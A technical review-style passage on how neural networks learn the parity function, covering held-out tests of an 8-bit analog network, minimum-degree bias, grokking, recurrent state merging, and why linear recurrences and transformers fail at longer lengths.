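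The theorem describes one point and does not show that training runs usually come near it. The networks are also unusual because they multiply their inputs and have no ReLU units. Still, the result is relevant to the small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues, which could not fit even their training strings. A loss that has stopped falling does not necessarily mean that the network has reached a local minimum, because on parity a very flat region would look the same.

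## What does success on held-out strings of the same length show?

Training sometimes produces weights that give the right parity on unseen strings. The analog network in *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (December 2025) got all 52 of its held-out 8-bit strings right. It has only 362 parameters and its design is published, so we can work out what that score rules out.

### How the 8-bit network works

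The network is an Energy Transformer. Like the associative memories that store XOR, it has an energy function and computes by moving downhill on it. Its state v is a list of 16 numbers that stands for the next token. Each bit of the string becomes one of two embeddings of the same length, one for 0 and one for 1. The state then changes over time according to

τ dv/dt = (attention average) + (pattern term) + a − v

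where τ sets the speed. The attention average is a weighted average of the eight embeddings. A bit gets more weight if its embedding resembles v, and each of the eight slots has a bias that raises or lowers its weight. The pattern term adds up 16 learned patterns, each multiplied by how far its match with v exceeds a threshold, or by zero if the match falls short. The last part, a − v, draws the state back towards a learned resting point a. Eventually the state stops moving, and a linear formula turns it into scores for 0 and 1.

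The two embeddings take 32 parameters, the patterns 256, the biases 40 and the final formula 34.

The designers trained the network on an ordinary computer, simulating one second of the circuit's time in 1,000 steps and running backpropagation through all of them. They also penalised any movement left at the end, so that the answer would not depend on exactly when the hardware read it. They did not build the circuit, so the 100% score comes from a simulation.

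The paper doesn't state the size of the training set, how the 52 strings were chosen or the number of runs. At most 204 of the 256 possible strings remained for training. Since 20% of 256 is 51.2, which rounds up to 52, the designers probably used a random 80/20 split, and the calculations below assume this. The paper calls the 52 strings a validation set, and experimenters often use validation strings to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. If that happened here, the test was somewhat easier than it looks.

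### What 52 out of 52 rules out

Guessing would get all 52 right about once in 4.5 quadrillion attempts (2⁵²).

Copying the answer from similar strings fails on parity, though it is a more serious possibility because it works well on many classification problems. Every 8-bit string has eight neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and all eight have the opposite parity. With 204 random strings in training, the chance that at least one of the 52 held-out strings has no neighbour in the training set is about 1 in 12,000. A program that copied the label of the nearest training string would therefore almost certainly get all 52 wrong.

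A wider vote does not help either. Suppose all 255 other strings vote for their own parity, and a vote's weight shrinks by a factor t for every bit in which the voter differs from the string in question. The votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one come to

−8t + 28t² − 56t³ + 70t⁴ − 56t⁵ + 28t⁶ − 8t⁷ + t⁸ = (1 − t)⁸ − 1

This is negative for every t between 0 and 1, so the vote always goes the wrong way.

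A kernel machine is a more flexible version of the same idea. It stores the training strings, learns a positive or negative weight for each, and scores a new string by adding up the weights, each multiplied by the similarity between its stored string and the new one. The most common similarity measure is the Gaussian, which for bits is t raised to the number of differing positions. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed in 2006 that parity is exponentially hard for Gaussian kernel methods. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) extends the result to every kernel whose similarity measure stays the same when both inputs are rotated in the same way. These include the kernel that describes very wide feed-forward networks whose weights barely move during training.

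For the 8-bit test it is possible to be more exact. Suppose a Gaussian kernel machine gets all 256 strings right. Solving for its weights shows that the weight on a string x must be a positive constant times

P(x)A(x) − c

where P(x) is +1 for one parity and −1 for the other, A(x) is positive, and c is the same for every string. If c is positive, the weight can be zero only on strings with P = +1, and if c is negative, only on strings with P = −1. So at least half of all the strings, 128 of them, must have nonzero weights. But the machine stores only training strings, which means that every held-out string has weight zero. If the 52 held-out strings include both parities, as a random choice practically always does, no Gaussian kernel machine trained on the other 204 can be right on all 256.

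*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) proves that any kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)2ᴸ examples to guarantee an expected squared error of ε on every parity over a subset of L bits. With 204 examples of 8 bits, the guaranteed error can be no lower than about 0.20. A model that memorises its 204 examples and outputs zero on the other 52 strings already achieves that. Because the bound concerns a guarantee across all these parities, it does not rule out success by a kernel designed for full parity.

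If the network is right on its training strings too, the result also rules out every model whose score is a polynomial of order below 8, because no such polynomial has the right sign on all 256 strings. Fitting the training data closely with a lower-order polynomial makes the held-out answers worse than chance. The 219 products of five or fewer signs are almost always enough to fit 204 random strings exactly. But if a polynomial has no order-8 term, its values multiplied by the correct signs sum to zero over all 256 strings. After an exact fit, the 204 training strings contribute +204, so the 52 held-out strings must contribute −204, or about −3.9 each on average, where a negative value means a wrong answer.

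If the 8-bit network is right on the training strings as well as the held-out ones, it computes an order-8 function, and it did not get the held-out strings right by copying neighbours or fitting a lower-order formula.

### Nine cases instead of 256

The score does not show how much of the rule the network had to infer, and the network's design suggests it may have had to infer little.

Position enters only through the eight attention biases. Write β for the constant that controls how sharply attention concentrates, and give slot A the positive number w(A) = exp(β × bias of slot A). The total attention on the ones in the string then depends on v and on

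W = the sum of w(A) over the slots that hold a 1

The total attention on the zeros depends on v and on the same sum taken over the slots that hold zeros, which equals a fixed total minus W. Because all the ones share one embedding and all the zeros share another, the attention average depends on the string only through W. This holds exactly if the attention units settle instantly, and the designers made them ten times faster than v.

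The rest of the network therefore receives the 8-bit string as a single number, W. If the eight biases are equal, W is proportional to the number of ones. If they are unequal, the score must still change sign at least eight times as W increases, because with fewer changes the sign of a polynomial of order below 8 could represent parity, which is impossible. Equal biases need exactly eight, so they are the simplest solution. The designers do not list the trained biases, so the claim that the network learned a function of the number of ones is only an inference from the specification.

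If it did, the learning problem was much smaller than 256 cases:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with that many | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Expected number in training | 0.8 | 6.4 | 22.3 | 44.6 | 55.8 | 44.6 | 22.3 | 6.4 | 0.8 |

A table with nine entries, one for each possible number of ones, could be filled in from the training strings and would give the correct parity for at least 50 of the 52 held-out strings. Only 00000000 and 11111111 can have a count that is missing from training, and there is a 63% chance that both are in the training set, which would make the table correct on every held-out string. Of the 2⁵² ways to label the held-out strings, at most four depend only on the number of ones and agree with the training data.

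On 8-bit strings this table and the parity rule are the same function, so no test on 8-bit strings can tell them apart. They differ on a string with nine ones, because the table has no entry for it.

A program could also score 52 out of 52 by storing all 204 training strings, finding one that differs from the new string in a single bit, and reversing its label. The only fact about parity it uses is that flipping a bit changes the answer. This works because the training set contains most 8-bit strings, and it would fail on longer strings with sparser data. With 19-bit strings and about 9,300 random training examples, only about 29% of new strings differ from a training string in a single bit.

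A better test would hold out every string with a particular number of ones, such as the 70 strings with four. A model that had memorised a label for each count would then have no label for four. A model that fitted a smooth curve through the neighbouring counts would also fail, because three and five are both odd and the curve would predict odd for four as well. To pass, a model would have to use the alternation between odd and even.

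### The choice of held-out strings

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied what networks do when the held-out strings share a property that the training strings lack. They held out part of the input space, trained on the rest, and asked which of the many functions that fit the training data the network had learned.

Suppose the last bit of an 8-bit string is always 0 in training. In sign form, s₈ is always +1, so the full parity s₁s₂…s₈ equals the seven-bit parity s₁s₂…s₇ on all 128 training strings. Both fit the data equally well, but the seven-bit parity has lower order. A network biased towards low-order functions will learn the seven-bit parity and will be wrong on every string that ends in 1.

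Abbe and colleagues call the lowest-order choice the minimum-degree interpolator. This is the function that fits the training data with the least possible weight on its highest-order terms, then on the next highest, and so on. They proved that networks with a fixed random hidden layer learn approximately this function if the target depends on a few bits out of many and the activation function meets certain conditions. They also proved the corresponding result for some linear networks when one input never changes.

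They found the same preference in transformers. In one experiment the target was the XOR of two bits in a 15-bit string, and the two bits were never both 1 in training. In sign form the target is s₁s₂, but s₁ + s₂ − 1 has the same values on the three remaining combinations. The transformer learned a function very close to this sum. When both bits are 1, the sum is −3, but the correct answer is +1.

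For an 8-bit network the effect of the split depends heavily on what the network tends to learn:

| Strings held out of training | Number | Right answers from the lowest-order fit | Right answers from a table of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 52 | not all, and worse than guessing on average score | at least 50 |
| All strings ending in 1 | 128 | 0 | at least 127 |
| All strings with seven or eight ones | 9 | 1 | none except by guessing |

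In the second row, the same split gives 0% for one learner and over 99% for another. A table of counts misses only 11111111, because the strings ending in 0 include every number of ones from zero to seven. Abbe and colleagues point out that a model that favours functions unaffected by the order of the bits may not need to see every rearrangement of a string. That advantage comes from the design of the model.

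An ordinary transformer trained on full parity with one bit frozen may not settle on the parity of the remaining bits. The preference for low order is strongest when the input contains many irrelevant bits, and full parity has none. Abbe and colleagues tested the parity of four bits with one of them frozen. When the string contained only those four bits, the transformer almost recovered the four-bit parity, including on the half of the strings it had never seen. When a few irrelevant bits were added, it quickly switched to the three-bit parity.

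The type of attention also matters. Language models use causal attention, in which each position collects information only from itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with causal attention on the XOR of two bits in a 16-bit string, with one of the two bits frozen. Without position signals, the transformers still learned the lower-order answer for most placements of the two bits. When the frozen bit was first in the string and its partner second, however, the learned function was about 0.45 times the lower-order answer plus 0.55 times the true one. These have opposite signs on the unseen strings, so the network was only barely right.

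In the third row of the table, the training strings have at most six ones. Only one polynomial of order 6 or lower fits them all, and it gives strings with seven ones a score of +127, when the right answer is −1. Abbe and colleagues prove more generally that if a network learns the lowest-order fit to parity on L bits from strings with at most r ones, its squared error exceeds the square of C(L − 1, r), the number of ways to choose r items from L − 1. They also trained a feed-forward network on 15-bit parity with the number of ones limited to between 6 and 10. As the limit tightened, the network learned less of the order-15 term and used more lower-order terms instead.

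This preference can help if the training set grows in stages. Abbe and colleagues first trained a network on strings with at most one 1, then on strings with at most two, and so on up to 30. At each stage, the lowest-order fit adds only products slightly larger than those already learned. The network learned 30-bit full parity this way, while the same network trained without stages failed even with 100,000 examples.

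Training strings can also be unrepresentative even when they leave nothing out completely. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) discusses parity on data where the bits are correlated. On such data, a simple function that mostly agrees with parity is easy to learn, but a predictor that also works on other strings is still hard to learn. If the held-out strings come from the same correlated source, the simple function will be accurate on most of them too.

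### Transformers checked on every string

The 8-bit result is a single score at the end of training. In two papers, the physicist Han Ma follows the learned function throughout training and checks it against every possible input.

Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, trained transformers with about 26,500 parameters on running parity for 11-bit strings. There are 2,048 such strings, few enough to test all of them at every saved stage of training. Ma counted a string as correct only if all the running parities were right, a much stricter measure than the share of correct bits.

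With 64 training examples, all 24 runs eventually fitted the training data perfectly. When they first did so, the median run got 5% of the unseen strings right.

Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, repeated this with 100 runs that shared the same 64 examples. Accuracy on individual running parities averaged 71% on unseen strings. A lookup table of the prefixes in the training set, with guesses for the rest, would average about 80%, so the 71% does not show partial success. Networks can memorise the short prefixes. The first three bits, for example, have only eight possible values, all of which are likely to occur among 64 examples. On the four longest prefixes, the networks were right 50.04% of the time and gave their answers with near-total confidence.

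The 64 examples were enough to determine the rule for a learner restricted to parities. Gaussian elimination on the same examples gave a rule that was right on all 2,048 strings. The networks were not restricted to parities, and their answers on unseen strings differed from run to run. On the four longest prefixes, two runs agreed on roughly 60% of the answers.

With 1,280 training examples, the outcome changed. Ma drew these at random with repeats, so they covered 963 different strings and left 1,085 unseen. In the 24 runs that Ma analysed, accuracy on unseen strings first passed 80% between epochs 51 and 168, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. These runs clearly generalised, since 80% accuracy means getting every running parity right on four out of five unseen strings.

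As strings get longer, the network needs to train on a smaller share of them. Ma estimated that a transformer needed about 1,100 examples for 11 bits, 2,600 for 15 bits and 9,300 for 19 bits to have an even chance of reaching 80% accuracy within 120 epochs. Allowing for repeats, those examples cover about 42% of all 11-bit strings but less than 2% of all 19-bit strings. High accuracy on 19 bits is therefore much stronger evidence that the network learned a rule, because most unseen strings have no close neighbour in the training set. A convolutional network, which combines each position with its immediate neighbours in every layer, needed only about 350 examples for 11 bits.

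### When the test takes place

Accuracy on unseen strings can also improve long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues named this delay grokking in 2022, after seeing it in small networks trained on tables of modular arithmetic. The networks fitted the training examples early but did poorly on unseen ones for a long time, then suddenly got those right. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla found the same delay on sparse parity in 2023. They traced it to a small group of hidden units that grew while the rest shrank, until that group determined the answers. A poor held-out score, like a flat loss on sparse parity, may only mean that training stopped too early.

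In Ma's transformers, by contrast, accuracy on training strings and on unseen strings rose at about the same time when there were 1,280 training examples. In an experiment with 16 runs of 600 epochs each, every run reached 80% accuracy on the full set of strings, later fell below 50%, and then climbed back above 80% at least once. These falls, which Ma calls retreats, began with the parities of the longest prefixes, while those of short prefixes stayed correct.

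Held-out accuracy often fell after it had risen, so the result depended on when a network was tested. In a set of 160 runs that shared one training set, 131 reached 80% within 150 epochs, and 108 of these later fell below 50% at some point. At epoch 150, 66 runs were above 80%, while 50 that had reached 80% earlier were below 50%. Testing only at that epoch would have shown a mixture of successes and failures, even though most of the networks had by then learned most of the rule. Keeping the best checkpoint of each run would have shown mostly successes.

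The size of the training steps seems to be part of the cause. Ma ran pairs of networks that were identical until they reached 80% accuracy, then gradually lowered the learning rate in one of each pair. In the 84 pairs that got that far, 79 of the networks with the lowered rate ended training at high accuracy, compared with 59 of those with a constant rate. The convolutional network stayed accurate after learning without this change, so retreats may be specific to certain architectures and training settings. There is no evidence that the 8-bit Energy Transformer had them, but they can't be ruled out without its training curve or the number of runs.

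Two networks with the same accuracy may have learned different functions. Ma measured this by writing a network's answers for one output position as a table with 32 rows, one for each setting of the first five bits, and 64 columns, one for each setting of the other six. For true parity, the first five bits only determine whether the answer is reversed, so any two rows are either identical or exact opposites, and the table has effectively one row pattern. Among networks that got between 18% and 22% of all strings right, the effective number of patterns in the long-prefix tables ranged from about 1.8 to 5.7. Some of these networks had almost the structure of parity and others were far from it, despite their similar accuracy.

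The differences shrink as accuracy rises but do not disappear. Between 88% and 92% accuracy, the effective number of patterns was always between 1.15 and 1.39. When a network recovered from a retreat, its long-prefix tables never exactly matched its earlier ones, and on average about 4% of the entries differed. Networks are guaranteed to have identical tables only if they are right on all 2,048 strings.

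The structure of the table can also change well before the accuracy does. Ma took 25 networks that had memorised 64 examples and continued training each in two ways, once with 1,216 new strings and once with the same number of repeats of the old ones. Within five steps, the networks given new strings had measurably simpler tables than those given repeats. After 25 steps, the networks given new strings still got only about 1.5% of those strings right, although the strings were now in their training set. Their accuracy on all 2,048 strings was not detectably higher than that of the networks given repeats until step 400.

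## How do recurrent networks extend parity to longer strings?

A table that lists the parity for each number of ones fails when a longer string has more ones than the table covers. A recurrent network can avoid this limit because it applies the same weights at every bit. If it has learned how each new bit changes the parity, it can apply that rule to a string of any length.

### Two states and four transitions

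A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, a starting state, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. The automaton for parity, which is the slip procedure in another form, is small enough to write out:

| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

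A recurrent network that stores the parity of the bits read so far is correct at every length, by induction. The empty string has no ones, so the network starts in the correct state, even. If the state is correct after t bits, it is also correct after t + 1, because the network keeps its state on a 0 and flips it on a 1. The proof only requires checking four transitions, one for each combination of state and input bit.

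A recurrent network has a hidden vector, a list of numbers that changes with each bit, instead of labelled states. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) defines such a network as implementing an automaton if every hidden vector it can reach can be assigned to one of the automaton's states, so that each step of the network matches a transition in the table. The induction then applies to the network too. The network may use hundreds of vectors for "even", provided that a 0 leads from each of them to an "even" vector and a 1 leads to an "odd" one.

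Training on short strings does not require a network to learn a rule that extends to longer ones, because the loss depends only on the short strings. A network trained on strings of up to ten bits could reach zero loss by giving each string its own hidden vector and mapping each vector to the right answer.

### From a tree to a finite automaton

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network on all 2,046 strings of one to ten bits and watched it go from that kind of memorising to the rule. The network had one layer of 100 ReLU units, each connected to all the others, with 10,602 weights and biases in total, about five per training string. They used stochastic gradient descent without momentum or a penalty on large weights, and started the weights at a tenth of the usual size.

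The training set contains every beginning of every string, so the network in effect gets the running parity as well as the final answer.

During training, the loss on longer strings at first stayed flat while the training loss fell, then dropped suddenly at all lengths at once. Van Rossem and Saxe tested strings of up to 10,000 bits, a thousand times longer than any in training, and the loss went to zero on those as well.

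To find out what the network was computing, they extracted an automaton from it after each pass through the data. Each training string contributes one state, the hidden vector that the network reaches at the end of the string. Vectors count as a single state if the distance between them is at most 1% of the vectors' standard deviation. The network's recurrent update determines the transitions between states, and its output layer determines the answer for each state. If two strings lead to the same vector, adding the same bits to both always produces the same output.

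At the start of training, the automaton had few states and random outputs, because small weights produce nearly identical vectors. The number of states then grew until they formed a complete tree, in which each string had its own state and each state branched in two for the next bit. This tree is a lookup table that fits the training data but does not determine the output for strings longer than ten bits. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Generalisation to longer strings depends on mergers between the states of ten-bit strings, at the tips of the tree, and those of shorter strings, because an eleventh bit then leads to a state that the network already has. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite and the network was right on long strings.

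The final automaton still had far more than two states. Van Rossem and Saxe simplified it with Hopcroft's algorithm, which merges states that give the same outputs for every possible continuation, and were left with the two-state automaton in the table above. This result is better evidence than any number of test strings, though it relies on treating close vectors as equal. Small differences between them could in principle grow over a long string, but the test at 10,000 bits suggests they don't.

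### Why states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe looked for a reason why gradient descent merges states even though the loss has no term that rewards merging. Suppose two strings have the same target, and the network is right on one and wrong on the other. Nearby hidden vectors produce similar outputs because the output layer is continuous. Moving the second string's hidden vector towards the first's therefore lowers the loss, and is sometimes the fastest way to do so.

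They turned this into a model of two nearby hidden vectors that gradient descent can move freely. The outputs for each continuation of the two strings are also free to change, and the model approximates them as linear functions of the vectors. The equations can then be solved exactly for the final distance between the two vectors, which is zero only under two conditions:

1. The two strings have the same target for every continuation in the training data.
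2. N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C

Here N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is below 1 and measures how much one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between two vectors, so smaller initial weights give a smaller G. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

For parity, the first condition means that only strings of the same parity can merge. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs merged, and all of them agreed on every future output. If that count comes from a single run, about a tenth of the roughly one million same-parity pairs in the training set merged, which fits with the many redundant states in the final automaton.

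The second condition is easier to meet for long strings. The shortest continuation is the empty one, so n = 0. If G is 0.1, each extra bit in the shorter string multiplies G⁻ᵐ by ten, while the number of continuations that fit within ten bits falls only by about half. Mergers in the experiment appeared only above a certain string length, as the model predicts.

The condition also predicts that more data and smaller initial weights should help, and van Rossem and Saxe varied both. Every run fitted its training strings perfectly, but accuracy on 30 strings of 100 bits jumped abruptly from chance (50%) to 100% as the training set grew and the initial weights shrank. Success on longer strings therefore depended on the size of the initial weights, which many experimenters would not think to report.

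A second version of the model may explain the tree. The network applies the same weights ten times to compute the hidden vector for a ten-bit string, so a small change in the weights moves that vector more than it moves the vector for a two-bit string. Two vectors that will eventually merge can drift apart at first because one moves faster. In the experiment, this was more common for pairs of strings with very different lengths.

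The theory is deliberately crude. It follows one pair of vectors at a time and lets them move independently, although in a real network they share all their weights, and it leaves out noise and weight penalties. Because C is unknown, the theory can't be used to predict how much data is enough. It also doesn't explain which vectors come close enough to interact, and many same-parity pairs above the length threshold never merged. But some checks support it. The linear approximation was good for the pairs that merged, and the average distance between vectors never fell during training, so merging was not a side effect of all the vectors shrinking together. Networks with tanh units in place of ReLUs behaved similarly, as did networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to seven states.

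### Guessing the weights

Long before these experiments, *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* showed that a small recurrent network can solve parity on long strings without training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew every weight at random between −100 and 100, ran the network on 100 training strings of 500 to 600 bits, and repeated this until a network got every string right.

A network with one hidden unit needed 2,906 draws on average, and one with ten needed 2,797. A variant whose hidden units had no connections to themselves needed only 250. The chance of passing 100 strings by tossing coins is about 1 in 10³⁰, so these networks were computing parity. They also got all 100 test strings right. Bengio and colleagues had earlier compared six training methods on shorter strings of 25 to 50 bits. Only simulated annealing, a form of random search that gradually becomes less random, reached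 zero error, and it took about 810,000 trials.

Guessing works here because weights this large push the units' outputs close to 0 or 1. The network is then practically a finite automaton even before training, and with one or two units it can implement only a few automata. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) say in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* that the solutions are dense in weight space and that precise weight values don't matter. Guessing is less effective when the input is noisy. With random noise of up to 0.2 added to each input, the one-unit network needed 41,400 draws.

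When a small recurrent network gets parity right on strings of hundreds of bits, its success may therefore provide very little evidence about the training method. Schmidhuber and colleagues recommend first trying random guessing on the same architecture, as a routine check. They add that a task solvable by guessing on one architecture can still be a useful test of another, and that guessing becomes hopeless for networks with many weights unless solutions are common among the possible weight settings. This objection applies less to van Rossem and Saxe's result. Their network failed at 100 bits when the starting weights were too large or there was too little training data, so its success depended on the training and not only on the architecture.

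### Why a linear recurrence can fail

Ordinary recurrent networks are slow on long inputs. Each step applies a nonlinear function to the result of the previous one, so a computer has to take the steps in order. Linear recurrent networks remove the nonlinear function from the recurrence and keep it only between layers. The computer can then combine steps in any grouping and process a long text in parallel. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, belong to this family. Each layer updates its state h by

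h(t) = A(x(t)) h(t−1) + B(x(t))

where A is a matrix and B a vector, both of which may depend on the current input.

A linear recurrence can compute parity. The one-bit recurrence for the running parity p can be rearranged as p(t) = (1 − 2x(t)) p(t−1) + x(t), which is linear in p. In sign form it is simpler still:

h(t) = (1 − 2x(t)) h(t−1), with h(0) = 1

The state stays the same at each 0 and changes sign at each 1. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) gives this as the minimal design for a linear model that tracks parity.

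The multiplier here depends on the input and is negative when the input is 1. Mamba's multipliers also depend on the input, but they can't be negative. Its matrix A is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier, and the standard formula for that multiplier can only produce values between 0 and 1.

On a string of ones, the input is the same at every step, so each number in the state follows h(t) = a h(t−1) + b with fixed a and b. If a is 0.9 and b is 1, the state approaches 10 and, in 32-bit arithmetic, stops changing after about 140 ones. Parity keeps alternating, so no output layer can recover it from a constant state. If a is above 1, the state grows until it overflows. If a is exactly 1, the state counts the ones, which works for longer, but the count eventually exceeds the available precision too. The output layer also has to convert the count to odd or even, and a ReLU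 layer needs about one unit for every possible count to do this.

*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) uses this argument to prove that no model of this kind with non-negative multipliers, including Mamba, recognises parity at all lengths in finite precision. Grazzi and colleagues extended the proof to matrices that are not diagonal. They showed that a linear recurrent network with finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if, in at least one layer and for some input, A has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Eigenvalues are the numbers by which a matrix multiplies certain vectors, and for a diagonal matrix they are the diagonal entries.

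A recurrent network can track parity by multiplying its state by −1 at each 1, which requires only a real eigenvalue. *Mamba-3* (2026) describes this operation as a half-turn in the plane, but goes too far in presenting it as a rotation that real eigenvalues cannot express. Complex eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations, become necessary for counting modulo 3, where the state has to return to its starting point after three steps. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) makes the same distinction between parity, for which negative eigenvalues are enough, and harder counting tasks, which need complex ones.

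The condition applies to the whole step from one bit to the next, so a step can meet it even if each of its components violates it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) multiplies two matrices whose only eigenvalue is 1. Their product has eigenvalues ½ ± (√3/2)i, which correspond to a rotation of a sixth of a turn. The state returns to its starting point after six ones, and its six positions alternate between odd and even counts.

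### Allowing negative multipliers

Grazzi and colleagues tested the theory with a very small change to Mamba, replacing its multiplier s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1 and requires no extra computation. They made the equivalent change to DeltaNet, a linear model whose matrix A is not diagonal. They trained each model on strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested it on strings of 40 to 256 bits, with tasks from a set that Delétang and colleagues designed for comparing architectures.

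Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) asked in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* whether one layer could supply input-dependent multipliers and another negative ones. Mamba's multipliers depend on the input but are never negative. S4D, an older state-space model, allows negative and complex multipliers but uses the same ones for every input. Khavari and colleagues trained each model, and a combination with one layer of each, on 8-bit strings and tested them on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

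| Experiment | Network | Multipliers | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grazzi and colleagues | Mamba | 0 to 1 | 50% |
| | Mamba, modified | −1 to 1 | 100% |
| | DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 51% |
| | DeltaNet, modified | −1 to 1 | 100% |
| | sLSTM (nonlinear) | | 100% |
| Khavari and colleagues | Mamba | 0 to 1, vary with input | 50% |
| | S4D | complex, same for all inputs | 50% |
| | Mamba layer and S4D layer | one of each | 50% |
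| | Plain recurrent network | | 100% |

The figures from Grazzi and colleagues are the best of three runs, converted from a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They show that gradient descent can find the rule when the architecture allows it, but not how often it does.

Khavari and colleagues also proved that the combination must fail, and their proof shows why testing on a string of ones may not reveal the failure. If an S4D layer multiplies its state by −1 at every step, the state alternates on 1111… exactly as parity does. But on 101010…, the layer has multiplied its state by (−1)² = 1 after each pair of bits. Over pairs, it therefore behaves like a layer with a non-negative multiplier, as does the Mamba layer. Both settle into a pattern that repeats every two bits, whereas the parity flips with every pair. For other complex multipliers, the proof uses longer blocks, each with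 a single 1 followed by enough zeros for every rotation in the network to return to its starting angle. Adding connections that skip layers doesn't prevent the failure. The proof covers only diagonal models and leaves out components such as layer normalisation, which rescales the values between layers.

Mamba and the combined model were right on 100% of the 8-bit training strings, and S4D on 99.7%. This is consistent with the theorems, which show only that such models must fail at some length, possibly far beyond 8. Models that fit 8-bit strings but drop to chance on longer ones may have memorised the training strings, as van Rossem and Saxe's network did in its tree phase. A different training method might have made them accurate on somewhat longer strings, but not on strings of every length.

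### Keeping the state from drifting

Even with negative multipliers, a linear recurrence cannot correct small errors. If training produces a multiplier of −0.99 for a 1 instead of −1, and an added term of 0.01, the state starts at 1 and changes sign correctly at first. But it also shrinks, and after about 530 ones the added term outweighs what is left and the sign stops changing. A nonlinear recurrence can push its state back to the nearest correct value after every bit, much as a threshold rounds the running parity to 0 or 1.

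Li and Lu (2026), in *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, compared recurrent models on parity, training on strings of 16 bits and testing on up to 64. A plain recurrent network with tanh units and a network that rotates a complex state both generalised perfectly. Li and Lu attribute the first result to tanh flattening out, which holds the state near one of two values. Mamba and their own model both lost accuracy as the strings got longer. Their model, which rotates the input and multiplies the previous state by a decay factor between 0 and 1, still beat Mamba by 5 to 15 percentage points on parity and counting modulo 3.

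Reusing the same weights at every step does not guarantee generalisation to longer inputs either. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, studied transformers that apply the same block once for each operation in the problem. The task was to track five coloured balls through a series of swaps. With two balls, this would amount to parity, since each swap reverses their order. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, the looped model tracked all five balls correctly in 90.6% of problems with 11 to 19 swaps, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary transformer that did a similar amount of computation. The looped model's accuracy fell to 4.6% with 20 to 40 swaps and to almost zero beyond 40. Adding absolute position signals lowered its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%, probably because the learned step had become tied to positions seen in training.

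*PAR* gets much further on a similar swapping task by training the prediction after loop k to match the state after k moves. It also rescales the hidden values after every loop so that they neither grow nor shrink. A language model trained this way on up to 32 moves was right on 95.5% of problems with 512 moves, averaged over six runs. In a related experiment with at most 16 training moves, the full method still worked at 16 times the training length. Without the rescaling, accuracy collapsed before 2.2 times the training length.

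## Why do transformers fail on parity strings longer than those they trained on?

A recurrent network takes one more step for every extra bit, while an ordinary transformer that answers in a single pass uses the same number of layers at every length. Some weight settings let the transformer compute parity at every length, but when trained on short strings it usually learns a separate answer for each number of ones in its training strings and no rule for larger numbers.

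### The experiments of 2022

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, on the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits, computing the loss only on the answer. The models had between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. When tested on strings of 3 to 40 bits, all four lost accuracy outside the training range in much the same way.

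They then kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. They trained the model on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested it on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and averaged about 50% outside it. The errors were systematic. The model tended to give one answer when zeros clearly outnumbered ones and the other when ones clearly outnumbered zeros, so its accuracy jumped between about 0% and nearly 100% from one count to the next.

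All these strings had the same length, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain the failure. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models count the ones and attach an answer to each count, instead of flipping a stored bit as they read. Networks with the same architecture, data and loss at the trained lengths could also perform very differently on longer strings if they were trained with different learning rates or batch sizes.

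Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared several architectures on 15 tasks. They trained on new strings of 1 to 40 symbols at every step and tested on strings of 41 to 500. They reported the best of ten runs to find out whether an architecture could learn the right rule at all.

On parity, a plain recurrent network and an LSTM both scored 100%, while the transformer scored 52.0%. A network that was right on every string up to 58 bits and guessed on all longer ones would also score 52%. The recurrent network's hidden vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of running parity and latest bit, so it had learned the two-state automaton and also stored the latest bit.

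Later experiments gave similar results. Butoi and colleagues' best transformer did well on short strings but not on long ones, and Altabaa and colleagues found in 2026 that large language models still struggled with parity when they answered directly.

### What attention does to a count

Attention produces a weighted average. If a position attends equally to all L bits, it receives the number of ones divided by L. Flipping one bit changes this average by 1/L, and the next feed-forward layer has to turn that small change into the opposite answer.

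| String length | Change in the average when one bit flips | Times the answer must change between all zeros and all ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

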